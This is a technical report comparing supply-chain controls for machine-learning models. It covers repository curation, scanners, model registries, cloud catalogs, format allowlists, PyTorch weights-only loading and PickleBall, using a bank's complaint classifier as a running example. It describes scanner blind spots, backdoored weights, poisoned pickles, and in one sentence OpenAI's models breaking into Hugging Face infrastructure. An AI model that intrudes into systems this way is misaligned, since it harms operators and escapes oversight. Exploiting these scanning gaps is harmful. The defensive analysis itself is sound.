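A Curation policy does not automatically cover files that Artifactory has already cached. According to JFrog's *Block Downloads from Cached Remote Repositories*, an administrator has to turn on two settings, one for the whole installation and one in each policy. The installation-wide setting only makes the per-policy setting available.

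Suppose the bank downloads the complaint classifier in March and JFrog identifies it as malicious in June. If both settings are on, Artifactory refuses the next request for it. Otherwise, Artifactory continues to give bank employees the cached copy, even though a new user at another company would be refused. Neither setting removes copies that employees downloaded before June.

Curation records each decision as an audit event. The log separates downloads that Curation blocked, approved, or let through in a dry run, and labels packages that no policy examined "Not Inspected". That category is worth checking because it shows where the rules have gaps. After a block, Curation can send a notification that includes the user's name, the repository and the policy responsible, as in the example in JFrog's *Curation Webhooks*.

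JFrog promotes this record as a permanent audit trail, but according to JFrog's *Curated Packages Audit Events*, the data is available for only 30 days. In the example, an investigator in June could not use it to see who downloaded the classifier in March unless the bank had exported the events to its own archive.

### Rules by threat and format: Prisma AIRS

Palo Alto Networks sells a different kind of rule in Prisma AIRS, the successor to Protect AI's Guardian. A program submits a model's location and receives a verdict of PASS or FAIL and a list of violations. The customer's own pipeline must stop the model after a FAIL, whereas Curation controls the download itself. But Prisma AIRS rules can be based on the files' contents and format.

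An administrator organises the rules in security groups. Each group covers one source of models, such as Hugging Face, an Amazon S3 storage bucket or local disks. Palo Alto Networks' *Default Security Groups and Rules* states that a group's source can't be changed later. Groups are separated this way because each source supplies different metadata. A group for Hugging Face can check a model's licence or whether Hugging Face has verified the organisation that published it. If the bank copies the same model to its own storage bucket, the group for that bucket can't run those checks. Palo Alto Networks has also added Artifactory as a source, so a company can use Curation to control downloads and Prisma AIRS to inspect the models it has stored.

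Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* describes the main checks:

- **Load-time code** covers code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, for instance from a pickle or from a malicious template in a GGUF file.
- **Run-time code** covers code that runs when the model handles a request, such as some Keras Lambda layers.
- **Known framework operators** flags a model with operators that are not standard in its framework.
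- **Approved file format** flags every format that is not on the company's list. The default list contains safetensors and its index files, JSON and YAML, so pickle fails.

Further rules look for suspicious components and for backdoors in a model's architecture, which change its behaviour when an input contains a particular trigger.

An administrator can set a rule to block, allow or do nothing. In "allowing" mode, the rule is active but violations do not block the model. This resembles a dry run in Curation, except that a company might keep a rule in this mode permanently because its models regularly break it. The operator rule cannot exempt individual operators, so a team with one trusted custom operator must either reject its own models or stop blocking unknown operators in that security group. The rule for suspicious components has the same limitation.

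A company can make finer distinctions with custom rules, which combine the results of built-in rules with labels that the company assigns to models. The example in Palo Alto Networks' *Custom Rules* rejects a model without a licence only if it is labelled for production. The bank could write a similar rule to accept pickles in development but refuse them in production, which no condition in Curation can do directly.

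Palo Alto Networks publishes a sample scan result in which a GGUF file breaks two rules, because its format is not approved and its template contains code that would run on loading. The scan rates one violation as critical and the other as medium, and returns FAIL. If the administrator had approved GGUF, the template code would still have broken the load-time rule. A file that breaks only the format rule may be harmless.

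No documented rule covers Python source in a model package. The load-time rule's examples include pickles, GGUF templates, archives that write files outside their own folder, and harmful configuration in NeMo and safetensors packages, but not the loader code that `trust_remote_code=True` would run.

### The complaint classifier under strict and lenient rules

The same package can pass or fail depending on which rules the bank has chosen, even if `python_model.pkl` contains ordinary scikit-learn objects and neither company's scanner finds malicious code in it.

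| Rules | How they apply to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curation, lenient: block known malicious packages | JFrog has not identified it as malicious | Artifactory delivers it |
| Curation, strict: allow only labelled packages | Nobody at the bank has labelled it | Artifactory refuses it |
| Prisma AIRS, lenient: block load-time code, allow any format | The scan finds no harmful code, and the format rule does not block | PASS |
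| Prisma AIRS, strict: block load-time code and unapproved formats | Pickle is not an approved format | FAIL |

Suppose that `text_cleaning.py` sends a copy of every complaint to an outside server. Judging by the file types and rules that the two companies document, none of the four results would change. The lenient rules would still admit the package, and the strict rules would still block it for reasons unrelated to the theft of customer data.

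This matters when somebody reviews the refusal, because a reviewer who sees that the model is in an unapproved format will probably examine the pickle, find it harmless and approve the package. The strict policy protects the bank only if the reviewer also reads the Python file. A package with safetensors weights and the same Python file would give the reviewer even less warning, because its weights are in an approved format. The case for limiting formats depends on what else the company does about loader code, which a later section covers.

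### When a rule blocks legitimate work

The usual objection to blocking is that it stops people from doing their jobs, and this has some force for models in particular. When Curation blocks a version of a Python or JavaScript package, it can often deliver the newest compliant version instead, so the build continues. JFrog does not list Hugging Face among the sources that support this, so a data scientist whose model is blocked has to find another or ask for an exception.

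JFrog calls such an exception a waiver. Each policy can refuse all waiver requests, send them to a designated group for approval, or approve them automatically. JFrog's *Manage Waivers* suggests automatic approval for "soft" rules, such as those on licences, where a company mainly wants developers to make a deliberate choice and leave a record of it. For malicious packages, automatic approval would make the block little more than a warning.

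A request can need several approvals. If two policies block the complaint classifier, one over its licence and the other over its age, the owners of both policies must approve it. This protects the bank from an approval by someone who understands only half of the problem, but one absent owner can delay a project.

An approved waiver applies to a version of a package in a particular repository, not to the person who requested it (Samrudh G R, 2026, *CURATION*). If the bank grants a waiver to a researcher who plans to open the classifier in a sandbox, a colleague using the same repository can download the classifier to an ordinary laptop. The reviewer should therefore judge the model as if anyone with access to that repository might load it.

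Waivers can last from 1 to 365 days, but they are permanent if nobody sets a limit. When a limited waiver expires, Artifactory blocks the model again, including the cached copy. To withdraw a waiver early, *CURATION* (Chauhan, 2026) instructs administrators to remove the label that records it and then clear the repository's cache. Waivers for packages that the Catalog has not yet analysed expire after two days by default and can never be permanent, although they cover every version of the package.

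Sonatype sells a competing repository firewall that quarantines components that violate policy at the proxy. An administrator can waive the violation for that stage alone, as Sonatype's *Waivers with Firewall* explains. Developers can then use the component while a second Sonatype product continues to enforce the policy at later stages. Sonatype describes this for software components in general. Applied to models, it would suit a data scientist who wants to evaluate the classifier before anyone decides whether it may handle real complaints.

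Companies can also reduce disruption by introducing rules gradually. JFrog's *Part 1*, the start of a workshop for new customers, acknowledges that blocking without preparation can disrupt development. JFrog recommends blocking known malicious packages first, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to download one. The customer then tests its other policies in dry runs for one to two weeks, counts the packages each would have blocked, and adjusts the policies before enforcing them. *Part 5* advises larger organisations to enforce the new rules one team at a time and to train each team beforehand.

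JFrog's experience with its own staff shows why the dry run is useful. *Shifting Further Left Than Left* (Manning, 2023) describes the first phase of a rollout to about 500 developers, which assessed roughly 11,000 distinct packages. It produced 184 findings for serious known vulnerabilities, 14 of which had no fix available, and about 1,550 for unmaintained packages, mostly from npm. If each finding was a separate package, blocking on vulnerabilities would have affected fewer than 2% of the packages, and blocking on maintenance about 14%. These were software packages and the figures are three years old, but the same difference could easily arise with models, because many useful ones come from research projects that nobody maintains.

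Some companies enforce only the least disruptive rule, which blocks malicious packages. Ford's published developer guide lists this as the only blocking policy on its repositories for Java, JavaScript, Python and other packages. Developers who request a blocked package receive an error message that names the policy and advises them to replace the package.

These arrangements answer part of the objection, because a company can start with a rule that rarely affects legitimate work and make exceptions to stricter ones. They do not show how much legitimate work the stricter rules stop. JFrog's 2026 report calculates a return of more than five times the investment for a company with 7,000 developers, but it gives no figures for wrongly blocked packages, the number of waivers customers grant or the time developers wait for them. A bank considering a strict rule for models would have to measure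 these itself during the dry run, and one or two weeks may be too short if its data scientists download new models only every few months.

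## Controlling registered models by permission and approval: Unity Catalog and cloud model catalogs

A company that trains its own models often needs the kind of code that a strict repository policy blocks. Suppose the bank's data scientist retrains the complaint classifier on the bank's own complaints. The new version is still a pickle with a Python file beside it, so a ban on pickles would stop the bank from using it. JFrog's online check for malicious code does not cover in-house models.

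Advocates of governance therefore want the registry to establish first who registered each model version, who approved it and who may run it, because in their view most of an enterprise's models come from its own staff and need code to work. If the classifier turns out to leak customer data, the bank can then find the person who registered it and revoke access in one place.

Good governance can also reduce the number of pickles that people share. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* recommends moving the training code through each environment to production, where an automated job trains the production model. The bank's reviewers could then read the source code that produced the pickle, which is much easier than reading the pickle itself. This approach helps little with models that outsiders trained. Databricks also accepts that retraining in every environment is sometimes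 too expensive.

The weakness of this approach is that an honest employee can register a dangerous package. If a data scientist downloads a malicious model and registers it, the registry records who did so and makes the model available to every colleague with permission to run it. The protection governance gives depends on what a person or tool examined before approval.

### How Unity Catalog controls a model

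Unity Catalog is Databricks' system for controlling access to data and models, and it includes a hosted version of MLflow's registry. Each model has a three-part name, such as `prod.complaints.classifier`, that gives its catalog, its schema (a subdivision of the catalog) and the model itself. A company can keep separate catalogs for staging and production, with different rules for each.

Users need the `USE CATALOG` and `USE SCHEMA` privileges to reach anything inside these containers. They also need a further right that depends on what they want to do:

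| Action | Further right |
|---|---|
| Create a new registered model | `CREATE_MODEL` on the schema |
| Add a version to an existing model | Ownership of the model |
| View the model or load it | `EXECUTE` on the model |
| Add or change a tag | Ownership, or `APPLY_TAG` on the model |
| Choose which version an alias refers to | Ownership |
| Delete a version or the whole model | Ownership |

`EXECUTE` covers both viewing and loading, so the bank cannot let a security reviewer look at a model in the catalog without also letting the reviewer run it. Reviewers can still download the files through MLflow and read them without loading the model.

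The privilege also applies to the registered model as a whole. If version 4 of the classifier looks dangerous, the bank cannot withdraw `EXECUTE` from that version alone, and withdrawing it from the model would also stop version 3, which may be handling real complaints. The owner could delete version 4, but deletion is permanent, and an investigator may want the files.

Most production jobs refer to a model version by an alias rather than a number. An alias is a movable name, such as `Champion`, that the owner assigns to the version that should be in use. When the owner moves `Champion` from version 3 to version 4, a nightly job that loads the `Champion` version picks up version 4 on its next run, without anyone editing the job. This is convenient for routine updates, but a bad version can reach production just as easily. A job that names version 3 explicitly avoids this problem because it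 keeps loading version 3 until someone edits it.

Approval in Unity Catalog is mostly a convention. Databricks suggests tags such as `validation_status:pending` and `validation_status:approved`, but these tags do not affect who has permission to load a model, so a user with `EXECUTE` can load a pending version unless the bank's own software checks the tag first.

To promote a model without retraining it, a user copies the version from the staging catalog to the production catalog. This requires `EXECUTE` on the staging model and ownership of the production one. Databricks says that customers need no other rules to govern promotion and deployment. These permissions may be enough for a small team, but they let one person promote a version and deploy it. To require a second person's approval, the bank could make an automated account the owner of the production model and have that account copy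 a version only after that person approves it.

Unity Catalog requires every model version to have a signature, which in MLflow describes the inputs a model expects and the outputs it returns. This is unrelated to a cryptographic signature, which proves who made a file. The complaint classifier's signature might specify one column of text as input and one category as output. A version that also copies each complaint to an outside server could have the same signature. MLflow can infer the signature from a sample input and the model's prediction for it, in which case the model has already run on the data scientist's machine before the registry receives it.

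The lineage record shows which MLflow experiment and run produced a version. It can also link the model to the tables used in training, although the training script usually has to log those tables explicitly. For a downloaded model, the lineage would begin with the run in which the data scientist logged it. Its origin on Hugging Face would appear only if the data scientist recorded it, for instance in a tag. Audit logs cover activity inside Databricks and help an investigator work out who was exposed.

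### Which controls examine the package

None of these controls inspects the code in a package. Privileges, versions, aliases, lineage and audit logs would work the same way if the bank replaced `text_cleaning.py` with a different file. The signature describes the model's interface but not how the model produces its answers.

Pamulapati, Wells and colleagues report in *Deploying Third-party models securely with the Databricks Data + AI Platform* that Databricks scans the models it hosts for customers by checking pickle imports and running ClamAV on the model files. For models that customers bring in themselves, they recommend using permissions to limit who can import and run them, and scanning them with a tool the customer operates. They prefer HiddenLayer's commercial scanner to ModelScan and Fickling because, they say, the free tools lack production-ready services. One of the four authors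 works for HiddenLayer, so the comparison isn't independent.

In the Databricks forum thread *How safe is Databricks workspaces with user files uploaded to workspace?*, Chiran-Gajula asked how to monitor uploaded models and other files. A Databricks employee replied that the platform does not automatically scan files uploaded to object storage. The employee recommended turning on the cloud provider's own malware scanning, such as Amazon GuardDuty for S3, and holding new files in a quarantine folder until they pass. Those scanners are general tools, so the bank would still have to find out how well they handle model formats.

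### From a new version to a HiddenLayer result

HiddenLayer sells an integration that scans models after users register them in Unity Catalog. Pearcy (2025), in *Integrating HiddenLayer’s Model Scanner with Databricks Unity Catalog*, describes how it works:

1. An administrator installs HiddenLayer's command-line tool, which adds several notebooks (documents containing runnable code) to the company's Databricks workspace. The administrator also chooses which catalogs and schemas to monitor.
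2. A data scientist registers a new model version in the usual way.
3. A notebook called `hl_monitor_models` runs on a schedule and looks for new versions in the chosen schemas.
4. When it finds one, a second notebook, `hl_scan_model`, sends the model to HiddenLayer's scanner.
5. The integration records the result in Unity Catalog as tags on the model version. One tag gives the scan's status, which is pending, done or failed. Another gives a threat level of safe, low, medium, high or critical. The full report is in HiddenLayer's own console.

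A new version isn't scanned until the next scheduled run, although Pearcy calls this real-time coverage. Until then, a colleague with `EXECUTE` can load it. Models in schemas that the administrator did not choose are never scanned. The scans probably run on a schedule because Unity Catalog has no webhooks, the automatic messages that Databricks' older registry could use to start a scan as soon as somebody registered a model or moved it to production. Pamulapati and colleagues describe that arrangement and note that it does not work in Unity Catalog.

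A bad result does not block the model. The process Pearcy describes ends with the tags and the report, and a `critical` tag does not change anyone's privileges. Pamulapati and colleagues also leave it to the customer to reject an unsafe model. A company that wants to stop such models from loading has to build that step itself.

The simplest approach is to have the deployment script read a model version's tags before the bank deploys it, and stop unless the scan is done and the threat level is safe. The script should also stop if the scan failed or there are no tags, since a script that blocks only `high` and `critical` would accept a model that HiddenLayer never successfully scanned. Unity Catalog's search functions cannot filter by tag, so the script has to fetch each version and read its tags individually.

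This check does nothing when somebody loads the model directly in a notebook. It also relies on tags that a model's owner can edit or delete, so a data scientist whose model received a bad result could remove the warning. For important models, the script could instead look up the result in HiddenLayer's console, where the data scientist may have no editing rights.

A stronger design uses the privileges that Unity Catalog already enforces. Data scientists register new models in an intake catalog where their colleagues have no `EXECUTE` privilege. After a clean scan, an automated account copies the version to the production catalog, where colleagues can use it. The person who registered the model could probably still run it during this quarantine, but everybody else would have to wait for the next scan.

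Both designs depend on the quality of the scan. In an earlier announcement with Microsoft, Dang, a vice president at HiddenLayer, says the scanner recognises all major model formats and analyses their layers, functions and modules. This leaves unclear whether it would open a separate Python file such as `text_cleaning.py`, so the bank should test this with a harmless example before relying on the tags.

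### Azure's scans of its own catalog

Microsoft has separate scans for the models in its public catalog and for the models that customers register themselves, so a clean result from one scan is not evidence about a model that only the other covers.

The catalog scan began in 2024. According to Dang, HiddenLayer's scanner examined open models before Microsoft added them to its curated collection. It checked for embedded malware, known and new vulnerabilities, backdoors that run code or contact a network, and signs of tampering in the model's layers. A note on the model's page, or model card, showed that it had passed. The scan did not cover models that customers had fine-tuned or imported directly from Hugging Face.

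Microsoft's later descriptions cover fewer models. In a post about its Azure AI Foundry platform, Microsoft lists the same four checks but applies them to its "highest-visibility models". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) still refers to a malware scan for high-visibility models in what is now Microsoft Foundry. The bank therefore can't assume that Microsoft has scanned every model in the catalog, and should look for the indication on the card.

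Before releasing DeepSeek R1, Microsoft had experts examine the source code and attack the system, but the model's card had no marker for this extra work. Microsoft also concedes that no scan can detect all malicious behaviour, and advises customers to base their trust mainly on what they know about a model's provider.

Azure has a stricter policy for the Hugging Face Collection, several thousand models that Microsoft and Hugging Face select together. Hugging Face (2026) describes the collection, which was in preview in July 2026, as limited to safetensors weights. The two companies inspect each repository for custom code and for signs that the model needs `trust_remote_code`. If a model needs third-party Python to load, they fix it or leave it out. According to the article, they can make exceptions after a rigorous review, so the ban on third-party code is not absolute. The article also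 lists a runtime for GGUF files, whose templates can contain code, so a customer who needs safetensors should check the individual model.

Microsoft downloads the weights for this collection once and stores them in Azure. It also builds the software that runs the models, scans that software for known vulnerabilities and signs it. The complaint classifier could join the collection only without its pickle and its Python file. Customers could not yet deploy their own weights through the same system in July, when Hugging Face still listed that option as planned.

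### Defender's scan of customers' own models

The relevant product for the bank's retrained classifier is Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security service that can scan models in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for building and registering models. *New innovations in Microsoft Defender* (parulseth, 2026) gave April 1, 2026 as the start of the scan's public preview. Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* lists no general release of the scan from May 1 to June 18. The limits below come from the June documentation, and Microsoft may have changed them by December 2026, as it often does during a preview.

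Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* lists the formats that Defender supports, including pickle, dill, joblib, NumPy, HDF5, TorchScript, TensorFlow SavedModel and TFLite, ONNX, safetensors and GGUF. It also lists some data formats (Arrow, MsgPack, PMML and JSON) and formats for exporting models to Java (POJO and MOJO). The list does not include the newer `.keras` format or Python source, so Defender would examine `python_model.pkl` but probably not `text_cleaning.py`.

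Defender cannot scan a model file larger than 10 GB. A single file of 16-bit weights reaches that size at about five billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. The limit applies to each file, and publishers often split large models into several files, so Defender could still scan many larger models. The complaint classifier is far below the limit.

The scan runs once a week, so a new model may go into service before Defender checks it. Defender does not support workspaces and registries that use a private link, which connects them to a company's network without exposing them to the public internet. This is a problem because companies with sensitive data are the most likely to use private links. If the bank keeps its complaint data behind one, it has to use another scanner or check the model before adding it to the workspace.

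Defender reports its findings as security recommendations attached to the model, with a severity rating and advice on fixing the problem. For high-confidence malware detections, it also sends an alert to the security team, according to parulseth. Neither response prevents anyone from loading the model. The announcement lists backdoors among the threats Defender can detect, whereas Microsoft's documentation lists malware, unsafe operators and exposed secrets such as passwords. The documentation is the safer guide for buyers until Microsoft explains what the backdoor check involves.

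Developers can add Defender's command-line tool to the automated pipeline that builds and releases a model, where it can block the release of an unscanned model. However, the customer has to install the tool in every pipeline, and it doesn't affect anyone who loads the registered model by hand.

Microsoft includes the scan in an existing Defender plan at no extra charge during the preview. If the licensing terms change at general release, Microsoft will notify customers and turn the feature off until they re-enable it. A bank that misses the notice could wrongly believe that its weekly scans are still running.

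### AWS: approval in SageMaker, format limits in Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies on approval to control a customer's model in SageMaker, its platform for building and deploying models. In Bedrock, its service for running large models, AWS restricts what a customer can import.

SageMaker's registry stores versions and metadata, tracks lineage and lets teams share models, according to AWS's *Model Registration Deployment with Model Registry*. Each version also has an approval status, which can be `PendingManualApproval`, `Approved` or `Rejected`. In projects that use AWS's templates, changing the status has the effects listed in AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*:

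| Change of status | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pending to approved | The pipeline deploys this version |
| Pending to rejected | Nothing |
| Rejected to approved | The pipeline deploys this version |
| Approved to rejected | The pipeline deploys the latest version that is still approved |

The last of these is useful in an emergency. If the bank finds a problem in version 4 of the classifier, it can reject that version, and the pipeline returns to the latest approved one. Without a template, the effect depends on what the customer has set up. According to AWS, approval starts a deployment if the customer has a suitable rule in EventBridge, a service that triggers actions in response to events.

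The approval may have nothing to do with security. AWS describes it as a decision about whether a model performs well enough, and does not mention scanning the package. A script can approve a version when it reaches a certain score, so no person has to be involved. A malicious classifier that sorts complaints accurately would pass such a test.

The same flexibility lets a customer add a security check. The bank's pipeline could first run a scanner, such as ModelScan or Prisma AIRS, and set the status to `Approved` only if the model passes both the scan and the accuracy test. Palo Alto Networks' *Local Scan AI Models Directly from Cloud Storages* describes how Prisma AIRS can scan models directly in Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud storage.

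Customers need to use much less judgement with Bedrock because it accepts few kinds of model. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* requires weights in safetensors format, a configuration file, and files for the tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. The architecture must be on AWS's list, which includes versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The tokenizer must be one of 14 supported types.

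These requirements leave little room for the loader code that safetensors weights may otherwise need. Bedrock identifies the architecture from the package and supports only designs that AWS already knows, so a team can't import a new kind of network by supplying code for it. The package can still contain instructions from its author, because a tokenizer's configuration can include a chat template. AWS's import requirements do not mention a malware scan.

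However, most of a bank's own models don't qualify for Bedrock's import feature. It accepts neither scikit-learn models nor embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. It also limits weights to 200 GB for text models and 100 GB for models that handle both text and images. The complaint classifier would have to stay in SageMaker, where the bank is responsible for the model's contents.

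### Google: relying on Hugging Face's label

Google's catalog, Model Garden, was part of Vertex AI, which is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Google Cloud, *Model Garden on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*). The catalog includes models from Google, commercial partners and Hugging Face, and the checks on each model depend on where it comes from.

For partners' models, Google Cloud scans the stored weights to confirm that they are authentic. For models from Hugging Face, it relies on scans by Hugging Face and its outside scanning service, which check for malware, pickles, Keras Lambda layers and secrets. If those scans flag a model as unsafe, Model Garden blocks its deployment. This is stricter than Hugging Face's policy, which only warns users.

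Models with a less serious result can still be deployed. Google Cloud's *Overview of Model Garden* says that the catalog marks models that are suspicious or may run remote code, and leaves customers to decide whether to use them after a thorough review. This category could be large, because the "caution" label is common on Hugging Face.

Google's rule also inherits Hugging Face's mistakes. It would not have stopped the two Skops exploits that the site labelled "Safe".

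These scans apply to models that Google offers in its catalog. Google does not say that they cover models that customers upload to their own registry, so the bank should assume that nobody has examined its classifier there. In June 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, described a risk to uploaded models. A flaw, since fixed, in the function that uploads models to Google's platform let an attacker replace the customer's model with a poisoned pickle, which ran the attacker's code when the platform loaded it.

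### When the name no longer identifies the publisher

Every permission system relies on the assumption that the files in the registry are the ones the named person put there. The attack that Unit 42 described challenges that assumption. The bank's records would have correctly shown a trusted employee registering the classifier, but the files would have come from somebody else.

In February 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed a second flaw with a similar result. Some versions of Vertex AI Experiments let an attacker without an account steal or poison other customers' models and run code in their environments. Google said customers did not need to do anything to fix it. Such flaws are presumably rare, and they would also undermine a scan if an attacker replaced the model after it was scanned. A company can reduce the risk by recording a checksum when it approves a model and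 checking the stored files against it before deployment.

A Hugging Face model's name begins with the name of the account that owns it, and accounts can disappear or change owners. Unit 42 found that catalogs that fetch a deleted or transferred model by name could deliver a different owner's files, which could let an attacker run code on Azure AI Foundry and Google's Vertex AI. An employee who approves a publisher by name could therefore be approving files from someone else. Keeping an approved copy, as Microsoft does for the Hugging Face Collection, avoids looking up the name again at each deployment.

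The services differ most in whether they examine a customer's own models and in what follows a bad result:

| Service | Models covered | Content scan | Format limits | Result of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity Catalog | Customer's registered models | None | Input and output schema required | Customer decides |
| Unity Catalog with HiddenLayer | New versions in chosen schemas | Scheduled | Not specified | Tags and a report; customer must build any block |
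| Azure curated catalog | High-visibility models | Before release | Not specified | Microsoft decides before release |
| Azure Hugging Face Collection | Selected public models | Before listing, including custom code | Safetensors | Model fixed or excluded |
| Defender for Cloud preview | Customer's models in Azure Machine Learning | Weekly | Listed formats, up to 10 GB per file | Recommendation or alert; optional pipeline block |
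| SageMaker registry | Customer's registered models | None described | Not specified | Customer sets the approval status |
| Bedrock import | Customer's language models | None described | Safetensors and listed architectures | Unsupported models cannot be imported |
| Google Model Garden | Public models from Hugging Face | By Hugging Face and its scanning partner | Not specified | Unsafe models blocked, suspicious ones marked |
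| Google model registry | Customer's uploaded models | Outside the Model Garden scans | Not specified | Customer decides |

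## Refusing code or confining it when the model loads

Each control described so far depends on a person or tool correctly judging a package's contents, and several would never open `text_cleaning.py`. The strictest approach is meant to avoid that judgement. An organisation admits only formats that cannot execute code and runs any exceptions where they can do little harm. The rationale is that a company can check a file's format or a process's network access far more reliably than a stranger's intentions. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, supports both measures. It rates safetensors as the safest format, though the most limited in what it supports, and advises users to run untrusted models in a container or virtual machine. Some vendors already restrict formats. Bedrock's import feature requires safetensors weights, and Prisma AIRS has a rule for approved formats.

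### Intake under a format allowlist

A format allowlist specifies the file types that a model package may contain and blocks all others. For language models, a short list might allow safetensors for weights, JSON for configuration and plain text for vocabularies. The allowlist therefore blocks unfamiliar formats, which a scanner might skip.

The list has to cover every file, because many repositories offer the same weights in two formats. *PickleBall* reports that in March 2025, popular repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.70 billion monthly downloads. Publishers often keep the pickle for older software. Some fine-tuned language models also come with a small pickle that records only the training settings. A company that only wants to run the model can usually delete both kinds of pickle.

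The intake process could work like this:

1. An isolated machine downloads one fixed revision of the package and records a checksum for each file.
2. A program identifies every file by its contents as well as its name.
3. The program keeps the files in approved formats and deletes those that the model doesn't need.
4. A converter extracts any remaining weights and saves them in a tensor-only format.
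5. An engineer replaces the author's Python with loader code that the organisation has reviewed and stores itself.
6. The engineer compares the new package's outputs with the original's on sample inputs, and registers only the new package.

The second step matters because file extensions don't reliably show whether a file uses pickle. *DITTO* found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 1,266 of these, and testing showed that 580 of the 1,266 (46%) didn't need pickle. A `.npy` file, for example, can hold plain numbers or pickled Python objects. The program also has to open archives, since the pickle in a PyTorch checkpoint is a file named `data.pkl` inside the archive.

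Conversion is the riskiest step, because the converter may have to load the pickle in full. The converter therefore needs to be isolated like any other untrusted program. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure in July 2026 through the systems that process datasets. A conversion service would be a similar target, because it also constantly opens files from strangers.

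A malicious pickle could take over the process that converts it, so the receiving system should check that the converted file is well-formed safetensors and that its arrays have the expected names and shapes. Conversion preserves the weights' values, so a backdoor in the weights would survive it.

Using reviewed loader code again relies on human judgement, but the organisation needs only one review per architecture rather than one per package. The code also stays the same until the organisation changes it. Siddiq and colleagues describe a scenario where an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account and alters the code in a popular repository. A company that uses its own copy of the code would not receive the alteration.

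### What the complaint classifier loses

Safetensors cannot store a scikit-learn pipeline, so the bank would have to take the pipeline apart. If the classifier counts words and then applies a linear formula, its learned content is a vocabulary, arrays of weights and the category names. The bank can store the arrays as safetensors and the rest as JSON, then write a short program that rebuilds the pipeline with the bank's installed copy of scikit-learn.

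| Original file | Replacement | What the bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| `python_model.pkl` | Safetensors arrays and JSON settings | The original object, and possibly the ability to resume training it |
| `text_cleaning.py` | The bank's own cleaning routine | Certainty that the text is prepared exactly as in training |
| `MLmodel` | A new file that names the bank's loader module | Any of the author's metadata that the bank doesn't copy |
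| `requirements.txt` | The bank's own list of pinned libraries | The versions that the author tested |

The second row is the most likely to cause trouble. If the bank's routine removes signatures in a slightly different way, the classifier receives text that differs from its training data, and its accuracy may fall without any error message. The bank has to test for this and repeat the work whenever a new version changes the pipeline's structure.

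Converting scikit-learn models to ONNX could save some of this effort, though many model types have no supported conversion. Digregorio and colleagues explain that the converter keeps the model's calculations and parameters but drops the original object and its custom code. The scikit-learn project calls ONNX the most secure option but recommends it only for running models, so a team that wants to continue training still needs the original model. If the bank accepts ONNX, its allowlist should exclude custom operators.

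Conversion is easier for XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees. All its models share a fixed structure that the library already defines, so the library can make predictions from a JSON file that contains no executable code.

### PyTorch's weights-only mode

Restricted loading is a compromise for organisations that can't give up pickle. The loader still follows the instructions in the pickle but refuses to import or call anything outside an allowlist. It checks each import or call as it comes up, so it doesn't have to predict them in advance as a scanner does.

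PyTorch's version is called weights-only mode. It permits the functions and classes needed to rebuild ordinary tensors, along with simple types such as numbers and dictionaries, and blocks all other imports. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the loading function has used this mode by default since version 2.6.

The mode suits developers who follow PyTorch's advice to save a "state dict", a dictionary of a model's parameters, rather than the whole model object. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki warned users before the switch that whole model objects would fail to load, and that NumPy arrays and some specialised tensors would need permission. Users can grant this permission by adding a class or function to the allowlist, either for the rest of the program or for a single block of code. Limiting it to a single block is safer because otherwise the permission also applies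 to every pickle the program opens later.

PyTorch can list the names in a checkpoint that need permission, although this list can miss types that the pickle builds while loading. The error message includes instructions for turning off weights-only mode if the user trusts the source, and a data scientist in a hurry may well do so.

Some libraries turn the mode off themselves. Flair, a text-processing library, does so because its models use classes that PyTorch does not permit. An administrator can override such libraries by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which applies the restriction to every call to PyTorch's loading function. Flair's models would then fail to load until somebody approved the classes they need.

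Weights-only mode has had serious flaws. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 torch* describes one in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0 that let a model run an attacker's commands even with the mode on. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another, fixed in version 2.10.0, in which a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch's *torch.load* still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source. The mode is a useful extra barrier in an up-to-date installation, but it doesn't replace a sandbox.

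As with safetensors, the user still has to get a model definition elsewhere, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that an unverified definition brings back the same risk. The mode doesn't apply to the complaint classifier, because scikit-learn models don't load through PyTorch.

### How PickleBall builds and enforces a policy

A single allowlist cannot fit every machine-learning library, since each has its own classes. PickleBall, a research tool, writes a separate policy for each library by analysing the library's source code. The user has to know which class the model should belong to. PickleBall starts from the definition of that class and works outwards:

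1. It puts the class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class defines its own method for rebuilding objects from a pickle.
3. If so, PickleBall permits pickles to import and call the function that this method returns, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
4. If not, PickleBall permits pickles to import the class and create instances of it, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
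5. It repeats the process until the queue is empty. Each class enters only once, so the analysis always ends.

PickleBall produces two lists, one of permitted imports and a much shorter one of permitted calls. For Flair, it allowed 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. Separating them helps because a pickle may have to refer to hundreds of classes, while an attacker usually needs to call a function. PickleBall works without the model's training program, which publishers rarely release.

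To enforce the policy, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module. It refuses any call that isn't on the second list, but it swaps a forbidden import for an inert placeholder that raises a security error only if something tries to use it. A model that contains leftover training records can therefore load and run normally as long as it never uses them. PickleBall also stops a pickle from renaming an imported object to make it look like a permitted one.

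In the researchers' tests, PickleBall stopped every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and a company has to do it again only when the library changes.

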